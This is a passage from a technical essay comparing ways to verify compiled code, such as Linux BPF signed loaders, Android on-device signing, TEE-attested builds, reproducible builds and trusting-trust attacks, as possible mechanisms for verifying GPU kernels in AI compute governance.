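A Linux security module is an add-on that can allow or deny an operation at fixed points called hooks. Under Singh's scheme, the modules decide in step 3, but the loader doesn't check the real programs until step 4. So a module could record that it had admitted a correctly signed program, and the loader could then detect tampered metadata and stop.

Blaise Boscaccy, a Microsoft engineer, proposed that the Linux kernel verify the maps together with the loader. *BPF signing LSM hook change rejected* (Alden, 2025) reports the argument that followed. Paul Moore, who maintains the security module (LSM) framework, supported Boscaccy, arguing that administrators should be able to set their own policies using complete information. James Bottomley, another Linux developer, argued that every integrity condition should be settled before the hook runs.

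KP Singh replied that a trusted loader that checks the hash gives the same protection as a signature on every part. A module can already refuse unsigned programs, and Singh asked repeatedly which policy needed more than that. Moore didn't have one specific case in mind. Starovoitov compared the loader to a self-extracting zip archive, whose signature covers the archive but not the files it unpacks. He also pointed out that any signing scheme is useless without a trusted build system. In October 2025, he rejected Boscaccy's change.

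The following year, Moore raised a more practical problem in *-next status as at v7.1-rc6* (2026). He asked how an administrator is supposed to know whether a particular loader checks its metadata correctly. The signature shows that the loader is authentic, but the loader's checking code could still have a bug. Someone would have to inspect every loader, including those from companies that don't publish their source.

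Singh seems right that a correct loader would stop tampered programs. But Moore's question matters more to an outside verifier, who would rather check one signature than read a loader's instructions.

### Hornet

Boscaccy turned the idea into a separate security module called Hornet. Moore accepted it into the security modules' development tree in May 2026, in the discussion of *[PATCH v7 6/10] security*.

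A Hornet signature covers the loader's instructions and a list of SHA-256 hashes of its maps. The Linux kernel documentation page *Hornet* lists seven possible verdicts, including "unsigned", "bad signature" and "partial signature", which means that the loader's signature doesn't include map hashes. Hornet passes the verdict to other security modules, which decide whether to reject an unsigned or partly signed program. After the verifier finishes, Hornet checks the maps and blocks the program if a listed map is missing.

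Hornet can confirm that the right maps are present, but not that each is in its proper place. If someone swapped two signed maps in a loader, the check would still pass.

The BPF maintainers objected that Hornet accessed BPF's internals to read the maps. Moore answered that Hornet changed no BPF code, that parts of Linux's networking code went further into those internals, and that administrators could turn Hornet off. He wanted users to be able to choose between the two schemes.

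Linus Torvalds, who has the final say on what goes into Linux, sided with the BPF maintainers in June 2026. He wrote that he was "not ever going to pull" Hornet and wanted it removed from linux-next, the tree where developers test changes for future releases. In *-next status as at v7.1-rc6*, Torvalds (2026) said he wasn't competent to judge between two ways of verifying a chain of hashes, so he had to rely on the maintainers. Three of them had objected and suggested alternatives, and he hadn't seen Hornet's supporters try any.

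Linux refuses to load a program with a bad signature but still loads one with no signature, so a security module can reject unsigned programs only if it receives the result of the signature check. Torvalds also saw no point in giving the module that result, since a program that fails the check doesn't load anyway, but this reasoning applies only to bad signatures.

### One signature for the loader and its payload

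Six days after that message, another BPF maintainer, Daniel Borkmann, proposed to do most of what the security developers wanted. In Borkmann (2026), *[PATCH bpf-next 0/5] Verify BPF signed loader at load time*, he defended Singh's chain of hashes as sound but accepted that the Linux kernel never verified the metadata itself. His version signs the actual bytes of both parts:

signature = Sign(loader ‖ metadata)

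The Linux kernel joins the two and verifies the signature before it calls the security modules for a decision. The loader no longer contains a check that could have a bug, and a reviewer can verify the signature offline with ordinary tools. Moore was surprised because Singh and Starovoitov had argued strongly against this approach. He called it a significant improvement and noted that it closely resembled Boscaccy's work from 2025.

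The remaining disagreement was over timing. Borkmann had moved the security modules' hook to after the signature check, and Moore, the security maintainer, worried that an attacker could make Linux reserve a lot of memory for a program it would reject. A reply in *[PATCH bpf-next v3 2/6] bpf* put the worst case at 8 megabytes and rejected a separate hook. Borkmann then moved the large memory reservations to after the hook. In Moore (2026), *[PATCH bpf-next v4 3/9] bpf*, the security maintainer offered to drop his formal objection if Borkmann combined the two changes in one patch, which the final version did. Borkmann (2026), in *[PATCH bpf-next v6 2/8] bpf*, estimates that Linux now reserves at most about 90 kilobytes before the decision.

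The BPF developers accepted the series on 8 July 2026, according to an automated notice from patchwork-bot+netdevbpf (2026), *[PATCH bpf-next v6 0/8] Verify BPF signed loader at load time*. Judging by the dates, it should have first appeared in Linux 7.3, which came out on 18 October according to Vaughan-Nichols (2026), *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage*. Developers have to regenerate loaders signed under the old scheme.

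Linux kernel documentation now describes only the combined signature. A program is either unsigned or fully verified, and Linux refuses to load a signed program that uses a map the signature doesn't cover. Linux doesn't require signatures by default, and no security module that comes with Linux enforces them yet, but an administrator can write a BPF program that does. *shirudo* (Fastabend, Borkmann and Mutsuzaki) presents a security platform that works this way and distributes urgent fixes as signed light skeletons. The company that runs the servers signs the fixes itself, so the signatures protect against intruders, including those with administrator rights.

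### What carries over to GPU kernels

The most useful lesson is to sign everything that the trusted compiler will take as input. For a GPU kernel, that means the IR and the permitted compiler settings, and perhaps limits on the launch arguments:

signature = Sign(IR ‖ settings ‖ launch limits)

The device should verify all of this before it admits the kernel. If an authority instead approved a compiler once and let it check each kernel's IR, as Singh's loader checked its metadata, the authority's log would show an approval that came before anyone had verified the kernel, and auditors would have to study the compiler to find out whether it made the check. The BPF developers' precautions against late changes also apply. The device should compile the same copy of the IR that it verified, and the host shouldn't be able to write to that copy.

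The BPF scheme also depends on conditions that wouldn't hold in a governance scheme. The trusted party is the Linux kernel, which already includes the verifier and the JIT compiler. An operator under a treaty could install a version of Linux without the check. It could also add its own public key, because BPF accepts user-supplied keys unless a security module forbids it.

A valid signature on a BPF program shows where the program came from, and the verifier separately checks that it is safe to run. NVIDIA's driver has no comparable safety check for PTX, so reviewers of GPU kernels would have to do more before signing. The machine-specific changes to a BPF program also mostly fill in numbers and addresses, while a GPU compiler rearranges the whole program, which leaves far more room for an error that changes what the program does.

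Neither BPF scheme handles programs generated at run time well. Cilium, a widely used networking tool, generates BPF programs on the server. In the discussion of *[PATCH 00/12] Signed BPF programs*, someone asked how signing would work for these and was told that a security policy should let certain trusted, signed applications load unsigned BPF programs. Moore suggested that Hornet could handle them by accepting other keys, so that a server could sign programs as it generates them.

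torch.compile has the same problem. When Inductor generates new Triton source in the middle of a job, the resulting Triton IR has no signature either. Dynamic shapes would make this rarer, but new branches and new models would still need new signatures. Signing IR therefore works for kernels that someone wrote in advance and that only need translating for a particular chip. For generated kernels, an exemption like Cilium's would let an operator run whatever it liked, unless the program that generates them is also beyond the operator's control.

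## The case for a trusted compiler that signs its own output

An authority could approve the compiler instead of signing each kernel, because kernels compiled at run time don't exist yet when the authority does its review. The compiler would run in an isolated environment that the operator can start and stop but not alter, and it would hold its own signing key. Researchers could submit any source code at any time, and the compiler would turn it into machine code and sign it. The accelerator would load any kernel with that signature. The authority would review one large program instead of thousands of kernels, and torch.compile could keep generating code in the middle of a job.

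Cilium's exemption for generated programs works because the company running the server also wants the protection. An operator under a treaty may not want it, so it would have to prove to the accelerator that the compiler is genuine. Attestation, a hardware-signed statement of what software a machine has loaded, can provide this proof. Android phones and some build services for ordinary software already combine isolated compilation with signing, though nobody designed them for AI governance.

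### Why Android phones compile their own system code

Phone makers compile Android's core libraries and preinstalled apps to machine code when they build the system image. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Configure ART*, this code works only while its dependencies stay the same, and an update to a system module will very likely make it unusable.

Since Android 12, the Android Runtime, which compiles and runs apps, can be updated without a full system update. After such an update, the phone may have to recompile the core libraries and the system server, a process that runs many of Android's basic services. The phone maker's signature doesn't cover these recompiled files, and malware that altered them could do a lot of damage.

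In the Android Open Source Project's *On-device signing architecture*, the phone itself signs the files it compiles. While the phone starts up, one program compiles the files, and another, odsign, hashes them and signs the list of hashes. At every later start, odsign verifies the signature and compares the files with the list. If a file doesn't match, the phone discards all the compiled files and makes new ones. If that fails, it falls back on just-in-time compilation.

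Malware that arrives later must not be able to use the signing key. Android divides start-up into numbered levels, and odsign's key works only at level 30, when the phone is running nothing but verified code. On some phones, Android derives a secret for each level from the one before:

K(*i* + 1) = HKDF(K(*i*), fixed text)

HKDF is a one-way function, so nobody can calculate K(30) from K(31), and the phone erases K(30) when it moves to the next level. Malware that starts running later can't use odsign's key or create another key for level 30.

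Compiling during start-up makes the phone slow to start after an update. Android can do the work before the restart instead, but apps are running then, and some might be malicious. The Android Open Source Project's *Use cases* describes an optional component that compiles the files in a protected virtual machine (VM), which the rest of Android can't tamper with:

1. The VM checks the hash of each input file against a trusted value.
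2. It compiles the files. Android stores the output, but the VM keeps track of the hashes.
3. If the whole compilation succeeds without an error, the VM signs the output.
4. At the next start, Android boots the VM again to confirm that the public key belongs to it.

The VM's key depends on a record of the software and settings it started with, so a VM with a modified compiler would have a different key. Android is an untrusted client. It can make the compilation fail, in which case the phone compiles the files during start-up, but it can't change the result.

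This is close to what an accelerator would need, except that Android's VM compiles a known set of system files and can reject anything that isn't on an allowlist. A compiler for researchers would have to accept code that is not known in advance.

### Attested builds

An attested build runs inside a TEE and produces hardware-signed evidence of its inputs and outputs. The SolarWinds attack of 2020 is one reason to want this evidence. Intruders on the company's build server added malicious code to its updates but left the source code clean, so reviewing the source would not have revealed the malicious code.

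Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Builds*, describe a design that can build almost any existing project:

1. The host starts a new TEE from a public system image, and the hardware records a measurement of it, *M*. A measurement is a hash of the software loaded.
2. A small program in the TEE, which I'll call the recorder here, starts a sandbox.
3. The sandbox downloads the source code and build instructions and reports their hash, *C*. The recorder accepts only one such report.
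4. The build runs in the sandbox, which then reports the hash of the finished file, *A*.
5. The hardware signs *M*, *C* and *A* together.
6. The signed statement goes into a public log, and the host destroys the TEE.

After downloading the file, a user hashes it and compares the result with *A*. The user also checks the hardware's signature, compares *M* with the value for the public image, and confirms that the log contains the statement.

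The sandbox is necessary because a build can run arbitrary code inside the TEE. The hardware protects the TEE only from the outside, and it measures only the software loaded at the start. Without a sandbox, a malicious build script could overwrite *C* in the recorder's memory with the hash of harmless source code. Hugenroth and colleagues tried two sandboxes, an ordinary container and gVisor, which intercepts every request a program makes to the operating system and is slower.

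The prototype built the Clang compiler and the Linux kernel without changes to the source, as well as five Debian packages that nobody had managed to build reproducibly. Builds in the ordinary container took about 14% longer, plus 42 seconds to start the TEE.

The signed statement doesn't prove that the output was compiled from the source. The build script comes with the source and can use the internet, so it could download a finished program and present it as the output, and the statement would still be true. Someone who read the script could notice the download, but an accelerator that automatically accepted every attested build would accept this one too.

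### What Kettle measures and signs

Arko and Asad (2026), in *Kettle*, present an open-source system that runs attested builds in virtual machines protected by AMD or Intel processors. The processor measures the firmware, the Linux kernel and its start-up options, the rest of the system image and Kettle itself. It combines each component with the measurement so far:

new measurement = H(old measurement ‖ H(component))

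Changing any component, or the order in which components load, changes the final value. Kettle's image is reproducible, so a verifier can compute the expected value from the source.

Kettle also hashes the source code, every dependency, the compiler and the output files, and lists the hashes in a provenance document. It then gets an attestation report from the processor. The report has a 64-byte field for data chosen by the software. Kettle fills half of the field with the document's SHA-256 hash and the rest with a random number from the person who requested the build. The processor's signature on the report therefore covers the document too, so Kettle doesn't need its own signing key.

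A verifier makes three checks:

- The report has a valid signature from a genuine processor, an approved measurement and the right random number.
- The hash of the provenance document matches the one in the report.
- The hash of the output file matches the one in the document.

Developers with secret source code can check an attestation report before sending the source over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected VM, so the machine's owner never sees the code. AI laboratories would probably want this for their kernels.

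Kettle doesn't yet have an inner sandbox, although Arko and Asad plan to add one. Until then, a malicious build might be able to interfere with the program that records it.

### A sketch for Triton and torch.compile

The following design is the author's own construction from the parts above. Nobody has tested it, and it leaves out many details.

| Part | Where it would run | Reason |
|---|---|---|
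| The researcher's program and Dynamo | Ordinary host | Dynamo works inside the program's own Python interpreter |
| AOTAutograd, Inductor, Triton, LLVM and ptxas | Sandbox in a TEE | They turn the captured graph into machine code |
| Recorder and signing key | Same TEE, outside the sandbox | A malicious input to the compiler shouldn't be able to reach them |
| Timing of candidate kernels | Host and accelerator | Timing needs a real GPU |
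| Admission check | Guarantee processor | It has to check the bytes that reach the accelerator |

When the TEE starts, the recorder creates a key pair and requests an attestation report that includes a hash of the public key. Kettle uses the same method to authenticate its encrypted connections. The guarantee processor checks the report against a list of approved compiler images and stores the public key. After that, a kernel goes through these steps:

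1. Dynamo captures a graph, and the host sends it to the TEE with the data types, sizes and GPU model. For a handwritten Triton kernel, the host sends the function's text and its specialization.
2. The recorder hashes this request and passes a copy to the sandbox.
3. The sandbox compiles the request and returns a cubin.
4. The recorder signs the hashes of the cubin and the request, together with the GPU model.
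5. The host sends the cubin and the signature to the guarantee processor, which verifies the signature and loads the kernel.

signature = Sign(H(cubin) ‖ H(request) ‖ GPU model)

The request can't include build instructions, so an operator couldn't submit a script that downloads a finished cubin. The compiler image would also have to disable Triton's plugins and replacement files, and probably the feature that lets programmers embed PTX in a Triton function. Triton normally runs in the researcher's own Python process, so engineers would need to separate it from that process.

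Autotuning is fairly easy to support, because the compiler can sign every candidate automatically and in almost no time. The host then times the candidates as usual. Reporting false timings would only slow down the host's own job. A search like Helion's would also work, since the host can use each round of timings to choose the next settings to submit. If the authority needed trustworthy timings, it could attach a GPU that supports confidential computing to the TEE.

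The host can store signed cubins and reuse them on the next run, as long as the key is still valid. If the key depended on the compiler's measurement, as it does in Android's VM, the same compiler would have the same key after a restart. A new compiler version would get a new key, and the accelerator could reject everything the old version had signed.

The TEE would run on an ordinary server processor, so NVIDIA wouldn't have to adapt ptxas for a guarantee processor. But the verifier would have to trust AMD or Intel as well as NVIDIA. Inductor also generates the host code that launches the kernels, and this code would run outside the TEE without a signature, so the operator could still choose the order of the launches and their arguments.

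### Attacks on the compiler

Kettle's design doesn't cover attacks by an owner who opens the machine and probes its memory. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) cites one such attack, TEE.fail, which extracts attestation keys by intercepting traffic between the processor and its memory, using equipment that costs less than $1,000. An operator with one of these keys could forge an attestation report for its own compiler, one that signs anything.

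Petrie and Aarne saw an advantage for the defender because an operator might have to defeat thousands of accelerators. If the accelerators all trust the same compiler, that advantage is undermined, since breaking into one server may be enough.

Imamura recommends that a neutral third party host the TEE, for example a cloud company with no reason to cheat for either side. The operator would then depend on the third party's service whenever a job needed a new kernel. Android has also moved some compilation off the phone, though to save time. Android Authority's *Android 16 has a new trick to speed up app installation* (2025) reports that phones can now get compiled app files from the cloud.

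Hugenroth and colleagues suggest another defence, in which TEEs from several manufacturers each compile the same source and the user accepts the result only if all the outputs match. An attacker would have to compromise every manufacturer's TEE. The compiler would need to give identical output every time. This defence could help rival states that trust different chipmakers.

An operator could also exploit bugs in the compiler. *TrustMee* (2026), a system for checking attestation evidence, relies on the Cranelift compiler to sandbox untrusted programs. Cranelift's security documentation lists two past bugs that produced faulty machine code and could have let a program escape. An operator could submit millions of strange kernels to look for similar bugs in Triton, LLVM or ptxas.

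The inner sandbox would not prevent this kind of attack. It protects the recorder's copy of the request, but if malicious input took over the compiler, the compiler could return any bytes as the finished cubin, and the recorder would sign them. If the TEE kept a record of the request, the authority would at least have that.

### Proving a compilation without trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a program ran correctly without relying on a TEE. In *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation*, Ron and Monperrus (2026) ran a small C compiler in a virtual machine that converts every step of a computation into mathematical constraints. This yields a proof that the compiler produced a specific output from a specific source, and the proof doesn't depend on a hardware key that an operator could steal.

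The tests covered 200 randomly generated programs and 52 files from two cryptographic libraries. For the random programs, compilation with a proof took a median of 79 seconds, about 8,600 times as long as the 0.009 seconds for ordinary compilation. The largest proofs were over 100 MB.

Checking a proof took about 50 seconds, long enough for a verifier with the source code to recompile the typical program more than 5,000 times. Proofs are far too slow for kernels that a job needs within seconds. Checking time grew little with program size, so proofs might make more sense for long compilations, but the compiler in this test was a teaching project with about 10,000 lines of code, far smaller than LLVM.

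### Provenance is not permission

Even if nobody breaks into the compiler, the scheme described so far would not stop forbidden work. Suppose a laboratory has agreed not to train models above a certain size. It submits its training kernels, the compiler signs them, and the accelerators run them. Each signature correctly shows which compiler made the kernel and from what source, but not whether the laboratory is allowed to use it. Arko and Asad acknowledge the same limit for ordinary software, where attestation "proves identity, not intent", so an attested build of backdoored source code still produces a backdoored program.

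I think the most important objection to a trusted compiler is that, if it signs everything, the only new restriction on the operator is that they can't use a different compiler. The compiler therefore needs a policy for what to sign.

Supporters could reply that the compiler is a good place to apply a rule about what kernels may do, because it receives the program in a readable form and the operator can't run a new kernel without it. Android's VM shows that a compiler can refuse inputs that aren't on a list. A compiler for research could instead refuse particular features, such as sending data directly to other GPUs. The authority could then separately sign a communication library that limits how many GPUs work together. The host could still move data between GPUs by other routes, so this rule would need support from the guarantee processor.

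Rules about a kernel's purpose are much harder to enforce. If AOTAutograd runs inside the TEE, the compiler can detect when it is deriving a backward pass and could reject the request, but this check would miss a handwritten backward pass. The compiler also handles only one request at a time, so it can't determine whether a matrix multiplication is for training or inference. An automatic rule could also easily miss an interpreter that a human reviewer might recognize.

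The compiler could also log each request in encrypted form for people to judge later. It would sign a kernel only after the log had confirmed the entry. Inspectors could ask to see a sample of the requests, or everything from a suspicious week. Researchers would not have to wait for approval, and a laboratory that broke the rules would leave evidence. But a log can't stop a violation while it is happening, and it shows only what the laboratory compiled, not how often it ran each kernel or on what data.

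### Auditing code that stays secret

A laboratory may not want inspectors to read its kernels at all. Imamura's paper, published in October 2026, proposes a way to prove that private code has passed an audit. One TEE builds the source code and another runs audit tools on it. Each produces a hardware-signed certificate, here slightly simplified:

build certificate: H(source), H(build settings), H(machine code)

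audit certificate: H(source), H(build settings), audit settings, verdict

The verifier checks that the build and audit certificates contain the same hashes for the source and the build settings, and that the machine code in use matches the build certificate. The verifier then knows that the running program came from source code that received the audit's verdict, without seeing the program or the source. The build and audit tools have to be public so that the verifier can inspect them. This approach is called property-based attestation because it establishes a property of the code, not just its identity.

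For kernels, the audit could run in the same TEE as the compiler, which would sign only code that passed. The authority would have to choose the audit settings because, as Imamura points out, a developer could otherwise run many different audits and show only the favourable results. What a pass establishes also depends on the tool. A formal proof can establish that a program has a property, while a fuzzer, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs, can show only that it found no failure.

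Imamura's prototype is much simpler than the full proposal. It checks the syntax of a Python script, scans it with a security tool called Bandit and produces a signed report from an Intel TEE. It doesn't include the build step or any GPU code. Tools for finding security flaws already exist, but a governance audit would have to identify forbidden work, and the source of a single kernel often doesn't contain enough information for that.

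## The case for reproducible builds

A compiler inside a TEE helps only if both sides trust the processor it runs on, and rival states may not have such a processor. China could suspect AMD or Intel of forging an attestation report for the American government, and the United States would have the same worry about a Chinese chip. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same inputs gets identical bytes. Each side can then compile a kernel on its own computers and compare hashes, without needing the other's hardware.

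For GPU kernels, this could work as follows:

1. A laboratory submits the kernel's source code, the compiler versions and options, and the GPU model.
2. Each party compiles the kernel on machines that it controls.
3. Each party hashes its cubin and signs the hash.
4. The accelerator loads the cubin if enough parties have signed the same hash.

Petrie and Aarne's check for *k* valid signatures out of *n* would handle the last step, and setting *k* = *n* = 2 would give each of two rivals a veto.

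Nobody seems to have built this for GPU kernels, but Bitcoin Core, the main Bitcoin software, is released in much the same way. According to Bitcoin Magazine, several contributors separately build each release with Guix, a package manager designed for reproducible builds, and publish their signatures. Builders don't have to be Bitcoin Core developers. In May 2026, *Matching Hashes* (0xB10C, 2026) reported that a three-year side project had produced exactly the same file with Nix, a different build system.

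Debian, a large Linux distribution, now automatically blocks new packages from its next release if nobody can reproduce them. It also blocks updates that make a reproducible package irreproducible. Gevers (2026) announced these rules in May in *bits from the release team* and added in a follow-up that maintainers can ask for an exception.

The scheme requires every builder to have the source code, a disadvantage that a TEE avoids. A laboratory could send its rivals only the PTX, but PTX is readable enough for them to learn most of what makes a kernel fast.

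### Why two builds of the same source differ

Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, list the usual causes:

| Cause | How it changes the file |
|---|---|
| Timestamps | The compiler writes the date of the build into the program |
| Paths | The program contains the name of the folder where someone compiled it |
| File order | Two file systems list the same files in different orders, and the build processes them in that order |
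| Archive details | An archive records each file's owner and modification time |
| Randomness | The compiler makes up random names |
| Uninitialized memory | Leftover bytes in memory affect the build |

Developers can prevent most of these problems once they know about them, for instance by fixing the date and always building in the same folder. Small differences in library versions are harder to find. When builders' hashes differ, they have to compare the files themselves, because the hashes don't show what went wrong.

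### The study of 115 TEE deployments

Reproducibility matters for TEEs too, because a verifier can't connect an attested hash to source code without rebuilding the software. The trusted compiler in the last section has the same problem, since somebody has to decide which compiler image to put on the approved list.

Wilde and colleagues tested how often such rebuilding works. They collected 115 deployments. Most came from a public list of open-source projects for SGX (an Intel TEE), and the rest came from Microsoft's and Google's cloud marketplaces. If a project provided its source code and a reference (an official hash or compiled program), they compiled the latest release and compared the hashes. If the build failed or the hashes didn't match, they asked the developers for help.

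| Outcome | Deployments |
|---|---|
| Source code, reference or both missing | 88 |
| Both available, but no match | 17 |
| Match after help from the developers | 3 |
| Match from public instructions alone | 7 |

Of the 115 deployments, 105 (91%) were not reproducible. The abstract gives the share without the necessary source code and reference as 80%, but 88 of 115 is 77%, and only 22 deployments lacked both.

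Some failures had simple causes. Microsoft's CCF matched once its developers revealed the folder they had used, `/_w/CCF`. Gramine's instructions named Ubuntu 22.04, but the official build came from Debian 11. Two other projects could never match because they create a new security certificate during every build and include it in the part that the TEE measures. The SGX version of Secret Network, a blockchain platform, could never match either because it contains a secret that its developers don't share.

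Most of the deployments failed before anyone could compile them, and 10 of the 27 that researchers could test matched, so I wouldn't read the 91% as a measure of how hard reproducible builds are. About a quarter of the sample was academic work, none of which was reproducible. Wilde and colleagues also interviewed 12 SGX developers, and 10 said they gave reproducibility no priority or hadn't considered it. An authority could change that by refusing to sign anything it can't rebuild.

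Using Nix, Bazel or Yocto seems to help. Outside academia, 3 of the 7 projects built with one of these tools were reproducible, compared with 3 of the 57 whose build system the researchers couldn't identify. The numbers are small, and developers who choose these tools probably already care more about reproducibility.

### What varies when compiling for a GPU

NVIDIA's nvcc compiler gives random names to some variables. In *Non-deterministic compilation when anonymous namespaces are used*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user took a file that only defined a constant, compiled it twice with CUDA 12.6, and got two different hashes. According to NVIDIA's nvcc manual, the option `-frandom-seed` replaces the random numbers in these names with ones derived from a fixed seed, so developers can get identical PTX and object files.

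There seem to be no public reports of ptxas producing different machine code from the same input, version and options. But it may be hard to guarantee that the options are the same. *PTXAS v13.0*, grigoryevko's attempt to reverse-engineer the program, identifies 1,294 internal settings with disguised names, which ptxas can read from environment variables and files. Builders would therefore need to start from an identical, clean environment.

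They should also avoid the compiler inside the driver. In a forum thread from the time of CUDA 8 and 9 (Allen, *JIT Details*), a programmer describes a kernel that at first worked whether ptxas or the driver compiled it. After a driver update, the driver-compiled kernel gave wrong results, while the ptxas-compiled one was still correct. The kernel may have had a bug that the new code exposed. Another contributor advised never assuming that the two compilers produce identical code, even when they come from the same CUDA release. With CUDA 11.1, Wenzel also got what looked like different code when compiling the same PTX with ptxas and at run time, and didn't know why (*Miscompilation of indirect call with an explicitly specified list of call targets*).

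In Triton, Inductor and XLA, autotuning is the most obvious source of differences between builds, because its choice depends on timing measurements. torch.compile also records which array sizes changed in earlier runs, so two builders with different records may treat different sizes as dynamic and generate different Triton source.

The builders don't all have to repeat the timing. One party can tune the kernel and submit the fastest settings with the source code. The others compile with those settings and don't need a GPU. The record of array sizes can also be a shared input, or every builder can start without one.

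Several existing settings remove some or all timing from the build. OpenXLA documents two for XLA. PyTorch's *torch.use_deterministic_algorithms* describes Inductor's deterministic mode, and NVIDIA documents a similar feature in Megatron, its library for training large models. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* describes a stricter approach, which is to turn off torch.compile.

| Software | How it chooses a kernel | What users give up |
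|---|---|---|
| XLA with complete saved results | Reuses earlier tuning and stops if a result is missing | Tuning for operations that are new to the job |
| XLA with autotuning off | Takes the default or first valid version | Often speed, since nothing looks for the fastest kernel |
| Inductor's deterministic mode | Takes the eager kernel for operations such as matrix multiplication and uses rules of thumb for sums | The gains from tuning these kernels |
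| Megatron's deterministic mode | Reuses saved tuning with Triton 3.4 or later, and otherwise takes the setting with the lowest estimated memory cost | Possibly speed with older versions of Triton |
| AMD's deterministic settings | Turn off torch.compile and autotuning | Fused and tuned kernels |

Inductor's mode turns off only the timing tests that could change a program's numerical results, so it doesn't guarantee identical machine code. For a kernel like the vector addition, block size affects the speed but not the sums, so Inductor may still time several versions and choose different ones on two machines.

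### Identical code and identical numbers

Computers round after each floating-point operation, so the order of additions can change the result. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 is 1, but 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) is 0, because the format can't represent −99,999,999, which rounds to −100,000,000.

On a GPU, thousands of threads may add to the same total in whatever order they happen to finish. OpenXLA notes that a single, unchanged program can therefore give different results each time it runs. The reverse also happens, since different machine code can give identical results:

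| | Identical results | Different results |
|---|---|---|
| **Identical machine code** | Each thread writes its own result, as in vector addition | Threads add to a shared total in varying order |
| **Different machine code** | Vector addition with two block sizes | A sum that two kernels split up differently |

A PyTorch developer's test in *verify determinism with inductor benchmark script* ran each model twice, the second time with deliberately distorted timings. Two models, BertForMaskedLM and GoogleFnet, gave different results between runs in Inductor's default mode but not in its deterministic mode. Even specialists can get these settings wrong. drisspg corrected earlier advice that fixed shapes and the default mode were enough to make FlexAttention deterministic. They are enough for the forward pass, but the backward pass also needs the deterministic setting.

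Requiring identical results can slow a program down or stop it from running. NVIDIA has a method of adding numbers that gives the same total on different GPU models, but on an H200 it takes 20–30% longer for large inputs. XLA can replace operations whose order varies with slower ones that sort the data first, and it will not compile a program that contains an operation with no deterministic version. PyTorch likewise stops with an error at certain operations, including some common loss functions.

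A scheme that compares cubins can avoid all of these overheads. A kernel whose threads add in random order can still compile to the same bytes on every builder's machine. The authority would have to fix the tuning choices, but it could let the kernel's numerical results vary between runs. Figures for the overhead of "determinism" in AI usually cover both fixed tuning choices and repeatable results, so they probably overstate the overhead of reproducible builds. Repeatable results are more useful to a verifier who wants to rerun part of a computation and compare the outputs.

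### Thompson's attack and Wheeler's test

Matching hashes have a well-known weakness, which the computer scientist Ken Thompson described in 1984. A compiler is itself a program that somebody has to compile, usually with an earlier version of itself. Thompson's attack takes advantage of this:

1. The attacker changes a compiler's source code so that it adds a backdoor whenever it compiles a particular program, such as one that checks passwords.
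2. The attacker also makes it recognize its own source code and add both tricks to any new copy of the compiler.
3. After compiling this version, the attacker restores the original source code.

The source is now clean, but anyone who compiles it with the infected compiler gets another infected compiler. Two builders who start with that compiler will get matching hashes and the same backdoor.

David A. Wheeler's answer, from 2005, is diverse double-compiling. Let *A* be the suspect compiler, *S* its source code and *T* a second compiler from an independent developer. The test has three steps:

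1. Compile *S* with *T* to get a new compiler, *X*.
2. Compile *S* with *X* to get another, *Y*.
3. Check whether *Y* and *A* are identical.

*X* and *A* will have different bytes because *T* and *A* translate code differently. But they come from the same source, so they should do the same job, and *Y*, the result of compiling *S* with *X*, should be identical to *A*. If *A* has a hidden backdoor that *T* doesn't have, *T* won't copy it into *X*, and *Y* won't match *A*. The test can't detect a backdoor that *A* and *T* share, and it only works if the compiler's output is reproducible.

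### An attack on a whole Linux distribution

Wheeler's test checks only the compiler. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (Malka, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a similar attack through strip, a small tool that removes unneeded information from finished programs. The target was NixOS, a Linux distribution based on Nix. NixOS builds all its software from source, but has to start with about 20 ready-made programs, called the seed.

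Malka and colleagues put an infected copy of strip in the seed. NixOS later compiled a new strip from clean source code and, as it does with most programs, ran the old strip on the result. The old copy infected the new one, which then infected other programs and the next copy of strip. NixOS's functional tests all passed, even though the infection was in 3,790 of the 3,791 programs in the finished graphical installer that the researchers could run from the command line. The exception was Firefox, whose build instructions turn strip off.

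Neither reproducible builds nor diverse double-compiling would have caught this attack. Repeating the build from the same seed produces the same infected files, and changing only the compiler doesn't help because the same `strip` program still runs on both results. The prototype is easy to spot because each infected program prints a message, but a real attacker could keep it silent for years.

Building the same program from different starting tools can help reveal tampering. If someone had tampered with only Nix's or only Guix's tools, 0xB10C's two copies of Bitcoin Core would probably not have matched. Guix has also shrunk the part of its seed that nobody can check against source code to a few hundred bytes, from which it builds everything else.

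Developers usually install PyTorch and Triton as finished packages. If two rival states downloaded the same packages and compiled the same kernel, matching outputs would show little about whether someone had tampered with the packages. Each state would have to build Triton and LLVM itself, preferably from a different seed.

### One closed compiler for everyone

Builds for NVIDIA GPUs are not fully independent, because every builder needs NVIDIA's ptxas. Matching cubins can show that nobody altered the compiler on one side's machines, but they can't rule out malicious behavior in the version NVIDIA ships. If ptxas added a hidden instruction to certain matrix kernels, every party would reproduce that instruction exactly and sign it.

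Outsiders can study ptxas only as a 37.7-megabyte compiled program. NVIDIA removed the function names, and grigoryevko found no LLVM code in it to serve as a guide. Grigoryevko lists names for only 319 of its 40,185 functions, or 0.8%.

Wheeler's test begins by compiling the suspect compiler's source code, and NVIDIA doesn't publish the source of ptxas. NVIDIA could perhaps let inspectors from each state read the source and build ptxas in a secure room. The inspectors could then compare their copy with the public one, and use Wheeler's test on the compiler they built it with. This would require a reproducible build of ptxas and a good deal of cooperation from NVIDIA.

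A replacement for ptxas would produce cubins that don't match NVIDIA's, even if neither compiler inserted malicious code, because two compilers rarely use the same registers and instruction order. The parties would have to agree to compile every kernel with the replacement, or run tests to compare how the two cubins behave.

An open compiler for NVIDIA hardware is hard to write. A contributor to the forum thread *Ptxas slow* advises against trying, because NVIDIA keeps its detailed hardware documentation secret and the work starts again with each new architecture. Ekstrand nevertheless introduced one in *nouveau,nvk* for Mesa, a collection of open-source graphics drivers. Its first version could run most of the standard tests for computing programs on Turing GPUs. The compiler is part of a graphics driver, though, and doesn't take PTX from CUDA or Triton as input. Booth, an open compiler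 for CUDA and Triton, generates only PTX for NVIDIA hardware (Zaneham, *Booth*), so its users still need ptxas or the driver.

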